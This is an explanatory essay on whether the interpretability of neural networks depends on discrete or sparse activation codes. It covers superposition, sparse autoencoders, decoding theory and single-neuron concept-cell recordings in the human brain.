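# Does the interpretability of neural networks depend on discrete activation codes?

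## What discrete, sparse and distributed codes are

A neural network is a collection of simple units with weighted connections between them. In an artificial network, each unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum before sending it on. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what most of the units are for. Interpretability research tries to work that out afterwards, and to explain in terms people can follow what a trained network computes and why it produces its outputs.

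When a language model reads a sentence, each layer represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand decimal numbers such as 0.31, −1.07 and 0.02. The numbers have no labels to show whether the vector records, for example, that the sentence is French or that it is a question. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) describes such representations as continuous, high-dimensional and lacking any built-in vocabulary, whereas people explain things in words, a few named items at a time. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) attributed part of the difficulty of understanding networks to hidden states that are "dense" and "continuous", and tried to build networks whose states are sparse and discrete instead.

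"Dense" and "continuous" are separate complaints, though, and two further ones usually travel with them.

### Four properties of a code

A code is the way a layer's activity represents features, which are properties of the input or of the computation, such as "this text is French". Codes can differ in how many units are active at once (few in a sparse code, many in a dense one) and in whether each feature corresponds to a single unit. They can also differ in whether activations take only a few separate values, such as 0 and 1, or any value at all, and in whether features overlap, so that the activity of one makes another harder to read. The table shows an invented layer of four units. Each row after the first changes one of these four properties and keeps the other three the same.

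| Code | How the layer stores features | Example input | Units 1 to 4 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | French on unit 1, question on unit 2, recipe on unit 3, polite on unit 4 | a French question | 1, 1, 0, 0 | |
| Denser | as in the starting code | a polite question, in French, about a recipe | 1, 1, 1, 1 | more units are active |
| Graded | as in the starting code | mostly French text, faintly a question | 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0 | any value is possible |
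| Rotated | French = (1, 1, 0, 0), question = (1, −1, 0, 0), recipe = (0, 0, 1, 1), polite = (0, 0, 1, −1) | a French statement | 1, 1, 0, 0 | features no longer line up with units |
| Overlapping | starting code, plus computer code, legal text, verse and sarcasm as −1 on units 1, 2, 3 and 4 | a French legal text | 1, −1, 0, 0 | eight features share four units |

The starting code and the rotated code give the same four numbers for different inputs. The rotated code has lost no information, since half the sum of units 1 and 2 still gives the exact strength of "French". A weighted sum of activations like this is called a linear readout. But unit 1 alone is no longer enough to tell how strong "French" is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why we should expect rotated codes in some layers. If no nonlinear function acts on a layer's units one by one, an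 engineer could rotate the layer's axes and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the model computes, so the individual units are not special. Where a nonlinear function does act on each unit, training somewhat favors features that line up with units, though often they do not.

In the overlapping code, the problem is instead that two features can cancel out. A French comment inside a computer program would add +1 and −1 to unit 1, leaving it at 0, as if neither feature were present. Even so, Elhage and colleagues found that some small networks they trained on artificial data stored features in opposite pairs, provided the features seldom occurred together.

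Discrete values alone do not make a code easy to read. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a code, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which four on-off units represent a set of coloured shapes, much as four bits can number sixteen items. Although the units are discrete, most individual colours and shapes cannot be picked out by a linear readout. The ASCII code for text characters, an example used in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* (Spratling and Johnson, 2004), is also discrete, and each of its bits is on for many unrelated characters. By contrast, the graded code in the table is easy to read, since 0.8 on unit 1 means "rather French".

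An explanation can use a discrete vocabulary even if the activations it describes take continuous values. A weather report lists a few named items (temperature, wind, pressure), each with a number that can vary continuously, and this doesn't make it hard to read. An explanation of a vector could likewise list named features with an amount beside each. The list has to be discrete because people need names, but the amounts can be continuous.

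### Local and distributed representation

The classical terms "local" and "distributed" come from cognitive science and do not correspond one-to-one to these four properties. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements stands for each entity, and each element takes part in representing many entities. Neither definition involves graded values. When Hinton and colleagues worked out how accurate distributed codes can be, they assumed for simplicity that every unit is either on or off.

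They favoured distributed codes because they are efficient and generalise well. When a network learns something about chimpanzees, it also changes how it responds to gorillas, because the two patterns are similar. But a single unit in such a code means little on its own. As Thorpe wrote in 1995, "individual units cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units" (quoted in Roy (2012), *A theory of the brain*). In the rotated code, for example, a value of 1 on unit 1 could belong to "French" or to "question", but the values of units 1 and 2 together specify exactly which.

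How firm is the distinction? Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply from 2010 to a defence of local codes, point out that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities. Their example is an early model of reading with one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is local for letters. For words it is distributed, because "time" activates four letter units and each of these also serves many other words. They also separate sparsity from the question of how unrelated the things are to which a unit responds. In the rodent hippocampus, where few neurons are active at any moment, the same neuron can mark quite different places in two similar environments. Interpretability researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, so a code can be sparse and still consist of polysemantic units.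 (Neuroscientists have a neighbouring term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to combinations of several variables.)

Spratling and Johnson go further and doubt that either of the usual tests works. Counting active units fails because a network with one unit per letter would have a local code when it is shown one letter and a distributed code when it is shown two, although the network hasn't changed. The other test is whether someone can name what each unit represents, but then anyone could turn a distributed code into a local one by inventing words for whatever its units respond to.

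Roy, who believes that local codes are widespread in the brain, accepts the naming test and treats it as the only difference between local and distributed codes. If unreadable units are what make a code distributed, then by definition nobody can read a distributed code one unit at a time, and no experiment could show otherwise. The open question is whether something other than a single unit, such as a pattern or a direction, can be read instead.

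### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Most current work on language models relies on the hypothesis that directions in activation space can be interpreted. Elhage and colleagues propose that each feature has its own direction, and that a layer's activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A layer of 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. When one feature is active, a readout for an overlapping feature then picks up a faint false signal. A network can tolerate this interference if few features are present at a time. Superposition would also explain polysemantic units, since some features must share units when there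 are more features than units.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a small second network which researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. In its basic form it takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

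$$z = S(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula is the encoder. It produces a list $z$ that is usually much longer than $h$, with one entry for each item of a learned dictionary; an item together with its activation is a latent. $S$ is the sparsity step, which leaves most entries at zero. One common rule, TopK, keeps the K largest entries and deletes the rest. Another sets negative entries to zero and adds a penalty during training. The second formula is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds up the columns of the active latents in proportion to their activations, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual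 training objective as the average over many activations of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second penalises codes that are not sparse, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two.

With the four directions of the rotated code as its dictionary, no constant vector and K = 1, an ideal SAE would rewrite the activation (0.8, 0.7, 0, 0.1) as 0.75 × "French", which is (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0). The remainder, (0.05, −0.05, 0, 0.1), is reconstruction error. It might be noise or something the model uses that the dictionary has missed. A low error would not show that the dictionary items are the right ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not guarantee that training recovers the features the model really has.

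An SAE's latents are sparse, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the model's hidden state need not be. The latents also take graded values; the "French" latent, for example, had a value of 0.75. A standard SAE therefore supplies a discrete vocabulary without discrete values. The codebook method of Tamkin and colleagues makes the values discrete too. It changes the model itself, replacing a layer's activation with the unweighted sum of the few vectors from a learned list that most resemble it, so each vector is either fully included or left out.

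### Readable, faithful, useful

Whether any of this improves understanding depends on what counts as success. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish a feature's meaning, its role in the model's mechanism and its usefulness for a task, and warn that success on one does not imply success on another. Three similar standards apply to every kind of evidence about codes.

An explanation is readable if a person can understand it and use it to predict when a feature will be active. A label based on a few examples that strongly activate the feature is weak evidence of this, and the evidence is much stronger if the label also predicts activity on new examples, including near misses.

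An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. A successful readout doesn't guarantee this. Olah gives the example of a network with one unit for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or blue square. A linear readout for "red" works perfectly because it can add up all the red units, yet the network has no "red" feature. Successful interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit along a direction that tracked a concept changed the model's answer, but through a pathway that is normally dormant. Hinton and colleagues raised a similar concern earlier about hand-built local networks. They wrote that it is easier to think one understands such networks, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

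An explanation is useful for oversight if it helps someone detect, predict or correct a model's behaviour better than they could without it. An oversight gain is a measured improvement of this kind over whatever the overseer would otherwise have used. An explanation can meet this standard without meeting the other two, and vice versa. For example, a set of latents might flag dangerous requests well without describing how the model handles them, and a faithful explanation might be too long for anyone to act on.

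### The thesis and its weaker forms

The strong thesis holds that humans cannot explain a network in terms they can understand unless it has discrete codes. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, comes close to this view. Cheng argues that if human-readable rules described everything a language model does, they would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from explicit IF-THEN rules. Because expert systems proved far weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists. The underlying reason, according to Cheng, is that all human cognitive tools, including mathematical formulas, are discrete, while networks are continuously coupled systems.

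The argument does not fully support its conclusion. The failure of expert systems shows that engineers who interviewed experts did not find adequate rules, not that none exist. A list of a billion rules might match a model and still be too long for anyone to understand, but making activations discrete would not shorten it. A continuous quantity can also have a short description. For example, "the distance fallen grows with the square of the time" describes one exactly with a handful of discrete symbols. Cheng is also concerned with complete explanations, which cover every input, and grants that local and approximate ones have scientific and safety value.

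Several weaker claims survive these objections, and they need different evidence.

1. Explanation needs separable parts. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note from 2022, compares a network's activations to a computer's memory, which people can understand only because it divides into variables they can think about one at a time. Readable units would make the work much easier on this view, but directions would do, and their values may be graded. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts even this much in his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A counter inside a program's loop is as discrete as anything can be, he observes, and yet it makes little sense until one understands the program around it.

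2. The explanation must be discrete, but the model need not be. *Probing the Latent World* proposes a separate discrete layer between a continuous model and the people interpreting it. The danger here is to faithfulness, since the added layer may impose boundaries that the model does not have.

3. Discrete or sparse codes make explanation easier without being necessary for it. Tamkin and colleagues give the practical reason: a researcher can collect every example on which an on-off code was active, whereas a graded unit is never quite off, and its weak activations may carry information that an inspection of the strong ones would miss. Testing this takes a comparison of codes in models that perform about equally well.

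4. Discrete or sparse codes produce an oversight gain. This is the claim with the most practical weight. Neat labels cannot establish it, and neither can a faithful account of a small circuit, unless someone with access to them catches problems that an equally well-equipped overseer without them would miss.

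## When overlapping features can be decoded: the theory

The number of items that a layer of ten on-off units can represent depends on the code. A local code represents ten items, one for each unit. A code that uses a pair of active units for each item represents 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. A dense code, in which any pattern can stand for an item, can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Capacity soon stops being a problem for dense codes as units are added. Foldiak and Endres (2008) estimate in *Sparse coding* that about 40 extra neurons would be enough to give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern.

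### Several items at once

These counts assume that the layer represents one item at a time. A local code can also represent any subset of its ten items at once, because switching on one unit doesn't change the others. Its 1,024 states correspond to the 1,024 subsets. A dense code assigns each state to a single item, which leaves none for combinations. Olah concludes that storing many unrelated items and combining items freely use up the same states, so *m* on-off units can represent either *m* features that combine freely or exponentially many features that never occur together.

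The pair code falls in between. Showing items {1, 2} and {3, 4} together switches on units 1 to 4, as does showing {1, 3} with {2, 4}, or {1, 4} with {2, 3}. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls items that wrongly appear to be present "ghost" items, and rates the number of items a code can represent at once as unlimited for local codes, several for sparse codes and one for dense codes. In larger layers, sparse codes do much better than the pair code suggests. Suppose 1,000 units represent a trillion items, each as a random set of ten units. Two items together activate at most 20 units, and the expected number of ghosts among the trillion items is less than a millionth. With twenty items at once, the expected number is in the tens of thousands.

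Even without ghosts, a sum of patterns may not show which features belong together. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a blue triangle next to a red square. If the code adds one pattern for each colour and each shape, a blue square next to a red triangle produces the same sum. A separate unit for each combination of colour and shape would prevent the confusion but require many more units.

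Psychologists call the ambiguity of added patterns the superposition catastrophe, a name older than interpretability researchers' use of "superposition" for features that outnumber dimensions. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Networks Learn Highly Selective Representations*, argue that it helps to explain why some neurons in the cortex are so selective. They trained a recurrent network, which retains earlier inputs through feedback among its hidden units, to hold several words in memory at once. The network developed units that each responded to a single letter or word, and more of them when it had to hold more words. One of its 200 hidden units, shown in Bowers (2017), *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, responded selectively to the word "cot". When the researchers trained the network to hold only one word at a time, it learned distributed codes, according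 to the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014).

Later experiments complicate the argument by showing that local codes are not the only way around the catastrophe. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, trained similar networks on 30 or 300 of 1,000 possible three-letter words. Both versions could recall lists of familiar words, but only those trained on 300 could also recall lists of new words. They found local codes in the networks that succeeded with new words. Earlier networks that had failed with new items had distributed codes, yet they could still recall lists of familiar items.

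Networks can also learn local codes without having to hold several items at once. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) trained feedforward networks on one input at a time. They found no local codes for random patterns under any of 36 combinations of input density, layer size and number of examples, but found some when a network learned to match several photographs of each person to one output. They say the exact conditions that produce local codes are not yet well understood.

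### How a small network filters interference

A network can tolerate overlap if its decoder filters out the false signals. Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to find out when training takes advantage of this. The model squeezes a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths into a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then tries to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

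Each strength is zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction representing feature $i$. The model multiplies $h$ by $W^{\top}$ to read each feature along its own direction, adds a constant from $b$ to each readout, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighting each feature by its importance $I_i$.

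Without the ReLU, the error behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2 .$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, while the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear version, the benefit of representing more features through overlap never outweighs the harm, so the network keeps only the $m$ most important features.

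The ReLU removes some of the errors that overlap causes. If an active feature's direction points partly opposite to an absent feature's direction, the readout for the absent feature is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. A negative constant in $b$ lets the ReLU remove small positive false signals too. Interference then causes most of its error when several features are active together, so overlap causes less error as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues trained one such network with five features and two dimensions. With dense features, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

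In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much sharing a dimension reduces errors in the smallest case. Two independent on-off features, each on with probability $p$, share one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder treats a positive $h$ as feature 1 and a negative $h$ as feature 2. It fails only when both features are on and cancel out, in which case it misses both, so the expected number of errors is $2p^2$. Storing only feature 1 and always guessing that feature 2 is off gives $p$ expected errors. For features that are on 1% of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the expected errors fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

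A linear readout misses most of this benefit. In the same example, even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A researcher who uses only linear readouts to look for a feature could therefore wrongly conclude that it is missing.

Filtering works less well for graded features, as the pentagon shows. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so with directions of length 1, a feature at strength 1 adds a false signal of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to each neighbour's readout. (The other two features receive −0.81, which the ReLU removes.) Subtracting a constant to cancel the 0.31 also reduces the true signal, but lengthening all five directions can make up for that. The output for a single active feature of strength $x$ is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.45x - 0.45)$. This is exact for on-off features that occur one at a time, since 1 becomes 1 and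 0 stays 0. But a feature at half strength comes out as 0.28, and one below 0.31 comes out as 0. The length of $h$ still gives the exact strength, so a more elaborate decoder could recover it.

Elhage and colleagues found abrupt transitions between leaving a feature out, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) separates partial representation, in which features outnumber dimensions but the network still drops some, from full representation, in which it keeps them all. A layer that uses superposition may therefore still leave out useful features. Shi and colleagues review a related model, by Scherlis and colleagues, in which sharing dimensions can help only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values. An on-off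 feature meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% or more than about 79% of the time, so common features can qualify as well as rare ones.

### Recovering a sparse vector

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing signals from few measurements, gives a more general condition. Suppose a layer with $M$ dimensions represents $N$ features by adding up their directions, and at most $K$ features are active at once. If the directions are suitable and the decoder has access to them, it can recover all the strengths with high probability once $M$ exceeds a constant times

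$$K \log (N/K).$$

For a million features with at most 100 active, this expression is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920. Depending on the constant, a layer with a few thousand dimensions might therefore be enough. The number of features active at once matters far more than the total number. Doubling the number active nearly doubles the expression, whereas multiplying the total by ten adds only about 230.

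Since $N$ is larger than $M$, many different lists of strengths produce the same activation vector. A standard decoder, basis pursuit, picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. If the true list is sparse, this recovers it as long as, roughly speaking, the directions in every small group are close to perpendicular, so that different sparse lists produce clearly different vectors. Randomly chosen directions usually meet this condition. The strengths can be any real numbers, so the guarantee depends on sparsity and does not require discreteness.

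This result relies on a powerful decoder. Shi and colleagues contrast it with a result by Garg and colleagues on linear readouts. For a single linear map to recover every sparse combination to within a fixed error, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as $K^2$ instead of $K$, where $K$ is the number of active features. With 100 active features, that means about 10,000 dimensions instead of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

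This matters for interpretability because the usual tools do not run basis pursuit. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof by O'Neill and colleagues that the much simpler encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder cannot achieve optimal recovery, however well it performs in practice. Each layer of the model under study is similarly limited, because it has only a few simple operations for decoding the previous layer. Basis pursuit might therefore recover some features that the next layer cannot.

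### Three features in a plane

A worked example separates the help that sparsity gives from the help that discreteness gives. It uses an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues also found in trained toy networks, with three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

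The activation is $h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$, where the strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are zero or positive. Because the three directions sum to zero, increasing all three strengths by the same amount leaves $h$ unchanged. For example, the strengths (0.9, 0.4, 0), (1.0, 0.5, 0.1) and (1.4, 0.9, 0.5) all give the point (0.7, 0.35).

If at least one feature is certain to be off, only (0.9, 0.4, 0) remains possible. To find it, a decoder can read $h$ along each of the three directions, which gives 0.7, −0.05 and −0.65. It then subtracts the smallest readout from all three, leaving 1.35, 0.6 and 0, and multiplies by 2/3 to get 0.9, 0.4 and 0. The same steps recover any graded strengths exactly, provided one of them is zero. The toy model's ReLU decoder, with no added constant, would return 0.7, 0 and 0 and miss the second feature. Shi and colleagues note that this ReLU decoder is exact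 here when only one feature is active.

If all three features can be active at any strength, no decoder can recover them, however the directions are arranged, because two coordinates cannot determine three independent numbers. Decoding them requires an extra fact that rules out the other solutions. In this example, the fact was that one feature is off, but knowing the total of the three strengths would also work.

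Now let each strength be either 0 or 1.

| Active features | Point in the plane |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) |

The eight patterns occupy seven points, the six corners of a regular hexagon and its centre, because "none" and "all" both fall at the centre. A simpler decoder now works for every pattern except "all". It reads each feature along its own direction and counts the feature as on if the result is above 0.25. If $w_1$ were 10% longer, "all" would move to (0.1, 0) and every pattern would have its own point, although a little noise could still make "none" and "all" hard to tell apart.

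On-off features can be decoded from just one dimension. A unit that adds 1 for the first feature, 2 for the second and 4 for the third takes a different value from 0 to 7 for each of the eight possible on-off patterns. With ten features, the unit would need 1,024 distinguishable levels, so this code uses fewer dimensions but needs more precision. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a finite number of dimensions limits how many messages a layer can hold only if its precision is also limited.

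Sparsity thus made the graded strengths recoverable, and discreteness separately made almost all the dense combinations recoverable. Neither is strictly necessary for decoding. The rotated code of the previous section had as many dimensions as features, and its directions were independent, so linear readouts would recover any combination of graded strengths.

### When nobody knows the directions

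All these decoders are given the feature directions. A researcher studying a trained network has only its activations and must also infer the directions, which is much harder. Identifiability is the question of whether the data determine those directions.

Suppose a researcher records many activations and finds that they always fall on the hexagon's six corners or its centre. Three on-off features, with up to two active at a time, could have produced them. So could six features, one for each corner, with at most one active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. If the corners are equally common, a method that rewards sparsity will select the six-feature dictionary even when the network was built with three. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone who decodes superposition after training also has to determine how many features to look for, whereas in a model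 with one feature per unit they can count the units.

Correlated features can also be hard to separate. If two features always occur together at the same strength, the activations contain no information that distinguishes them. If they only tend to occur together, a dictionary with an extra item for the pair may still be sparser than one with only the two originals. Whether that is an error depends on what the researcher wanted to find. Shi and colleagues note that correlated features can also help to reconstruct one another, so a trained network may place them close together.

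The directions of dense features may be impossible to identify from the activations. If every feature is always active and the strengths vary independently according to normal distributions, the activations are also normally distributed, and many different sets of directions explain them equally well. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that when equally important features were dense, the network stored arbitrary directions instead of individual features. Rare features are easier to identify because whenever one occurs alone, the activations lie along its direction. Sparsity therefore helps both in finding the directions and in recovering the strengths.

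Some theorems guarantee identification, but under strong assumptions. Klindt and colleagues build on a result by Reizinger and colleagues, who showed that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible training error represents the variables behind the data linearly. Klindt and colleagues then propose sparse coding to recover the individual variables. They acknowledge that the two steps still rest on conflicting assumptions. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, and such theories often assume dense variables, but the argument for sparse coding assumes sparse variables that outnumber the dimensions.

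Results for sparse autoencoders are also mixed. According to Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues showed that the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. They also report that Chen and colleagues showed one variant is guaranteed to recover the features if the activations arise in a particular way. Nobody can check these assumptions directly in a language model whose features are unknown.

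Polysemantic units are weak evidence that a network depends on superposition. Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough units to give every feature its own. Some units still came to represent several features, because random starting weights happened to favour the same unit for more than one feature, and a penalty or noise during training then preserved the arrangement. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes, including rotated codes and features that the network represents nonlinearly. A network full of polysemantic units might therefore have room for all its features. Giving each unit a clearer role would then reduce the network's capacity less than it would if the network depended on superposition.

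### Decodable, used and legible

A readout can succeed without revealing anything about what a network has learned. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Hänni and colleagues, in which a linear readout from a suitable network with random weights can recover whether any chosen pair of input features is active, although the network has not been trained. A similar readout from a trained network could succeed for the same reason. The number of features a layer can store is also a poor guide to how many the network computes with, because computing with features takes more room than storing them. For certain families of on-off tasks, Adler and Shavit proved that a network with a fixed number of layers of width $m$ and limited precision can handle at most about $m^2/\log m$ output features if it must be able to compute every task in the family. A layer of that width can store exponentially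 many features, as long as few are active together.

A legible code needs more than decodability. The earlier code with a trillion items, each a random set of ten units, is sparse and discrete, and a lookup table would decode it almost perfectly. But its individual units have no meaning, and similar items have unrelated patterns. Földiák compares such random codes with equally sparse codes whose units stand for meaningful properties. A random code can reveal only which item is present, while a code with meaningful units also shows how items resemble one another and can describe a new item through familiar properties. Földiák and Endres call codes with meaningful units explicit. If one part of the pattern means "tiger", a reader can ignore the part that represents the colour of the leaves.

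The mathematics of recovery does not establish whether the recovered features will be meaningful in this way. Klindt and colleagues assume that the true features are easier for people to interpret than mixtures of them, so they propose testing whether sparse coding has worked by measuring how easily people can interpret the features it finds. Elhage and colleagues are more cautious about equating features with concepts people understand. A program such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might rely on an important chemical structure that no human yet recognises. A dictionary that recovered this feature correctly would score worse on interpretability than one that replaced it with something familiar.

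## Recordings from single neurons in the human brain

The best-known evidence that a single unit can represent a nameable thing comes from the human medial temporal lobe, a brain region that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is important for memory. Some neurons there respond to only one person or landmark out of about a hundred tested. Researchers still disagree over whether this makes the code local.

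### How the recordings are made

Researchers can record from single neurons in people only when surgeons have a medical reason to implant electrodes. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Removing the tissue where the seizures begin may help some of them. If scans and scalp recordings can't locate that tissue, surgeons insert electrodes deep into the brain and monitor the patient for a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how a bundle of wires, each 40 micrometres thick, runs through the hollow electrode and sticks out a few millimetres beyond its tip. The wires pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons.

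One wire often picks up spikes from several neurons at once, so software sorts the spikes by shape, on the assumption that each neuron's spikes look alike. In one 16-minute recording, a single wire picked up 17,439 spikes. A neuron that produced about 1% of them responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and nobody could have seen this response in the unsorted recording.

In a first session of about half an hour, the patient looks at around 100 pictures. Each appears six times, for one second each time, in mixed order, and the patient presses a key to indicate whether it shows a person. The researchers choose things the patient knows well, such as celebrities, landmarks and relatives. Within hours, they run a second session with whatever made a neuron respond, showing new pictures of it, its name, or the same picture many times.

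This design can show that a neuron distinguishes one subject from the others in the set and also responds to new pictures of that subject. It can't show how the neuron would respond to the thousands of familiar things the researchers left out. It also can't show what depends on the neuron, because the researchers don't silence it and test what the patient can no longer do.

### Concept cells

In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues described a neuron that responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to none of 80 pictures of other people, landmarks and animals. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes two more cases from a 2009 paper by the same group. A neuron in the hippocampus fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another,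 in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the set. A spoken name shares no visual features with a photograph, so a hairstyle or the shape of a face cannot explain these responses. The group calls such neurons concept cells.

On average, neurons in these experiments responded to only 1–3% of the pictures. From their firing, a decoder could generally identify the person on the screen but not which picture of that person was shown. Rey and colleagues also review evidence that the same neurons fire when patients imagine or recall a picture's subject, and do not fire when the picture appears too briefly for the patient to recognise it. Roy describes an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which the firing of four such neurons controlled the mixture of two overlaid images. Patients tried to bring out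 one image by thinking about it, and succeeded in 596 of 864 trials.

Six presentations of each picture are too few to establish whether the responses are discrete as well as selective. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore used 30. They showed three pictures of each person, along with the written and spoken name, and found 35 responsive units among 450. When a unit responded to two pictures of the same person, the strength of the two responses differed significantly in only 20% of cases. Most stimuli produced either a unit's full response or none, which the researchers call a nearly binary code. Neurons in the visual cortex typically have graded responses instead.

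Names fitted this pattern less well. In 35% of cases, the response to a picture differed significantly in strength from the response to the written name, and many names produced no response. Only 28% of the people who activated a unit did so consistently through pictures, the written name and the spoken name. Cells like the one for Oprah Winfrey are therefore a minority even among concept cells.

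### The grandmother-cell dispute

The hypothesis that single neurons stand for single things is popularly known as the "grandmother cell" hypothesis, a name that comes from a joke. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts how the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who removed all the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother. The patient still understood what a mother was but had lost every association with his own, and the surgeon moved on to grandmother cells. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Konorski seriously proposed that the brain has "gnostic units" for complex objects such as faces. The idea fit neuroscientists' findings at the time that neurons respond selectively and become more specialised at later stages of visual processing.

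Barwich considers grandmother cells a failed idea, although no experiment refuted them, because researchers never settled what the term meant. It was unclear whether such a cell would respond only to the sight of a grandmother or also to her voice and the smell of her house, and whether it would respond to one particular grandmother or to any. Barwich also argues that the vague term obscured other explanations for why neurons respond selectively, above all sparse coding by small, overlapping groups of neurons.

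Roy (2020), in a commentary also titled *The Value of Failure in Science*, replies that concept cells and grandmother cells have the same defining properties. Both are selective, abstract and meaningful, and respond across the senses, so any argument against one applies to the other. Roy adds that a neuron with a meaning of its own cannot belong to a population code, even a sparse one. The first point answers the charge of vagueness for anyone who adopts Roy's definition. But the second assumes that a neuron has a meaning of its own, which would have to be established from the recordings. A neuron can appear to have one meaning when tested with 100 pictures but not when tested with more.

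In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers defends a more precise version. Each such neuron codes for one familiar category, such as a word, a kind of object or a known person. It may also respond, more weakly, to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. The Oprah Winfrey neuron's weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg would fit this account.

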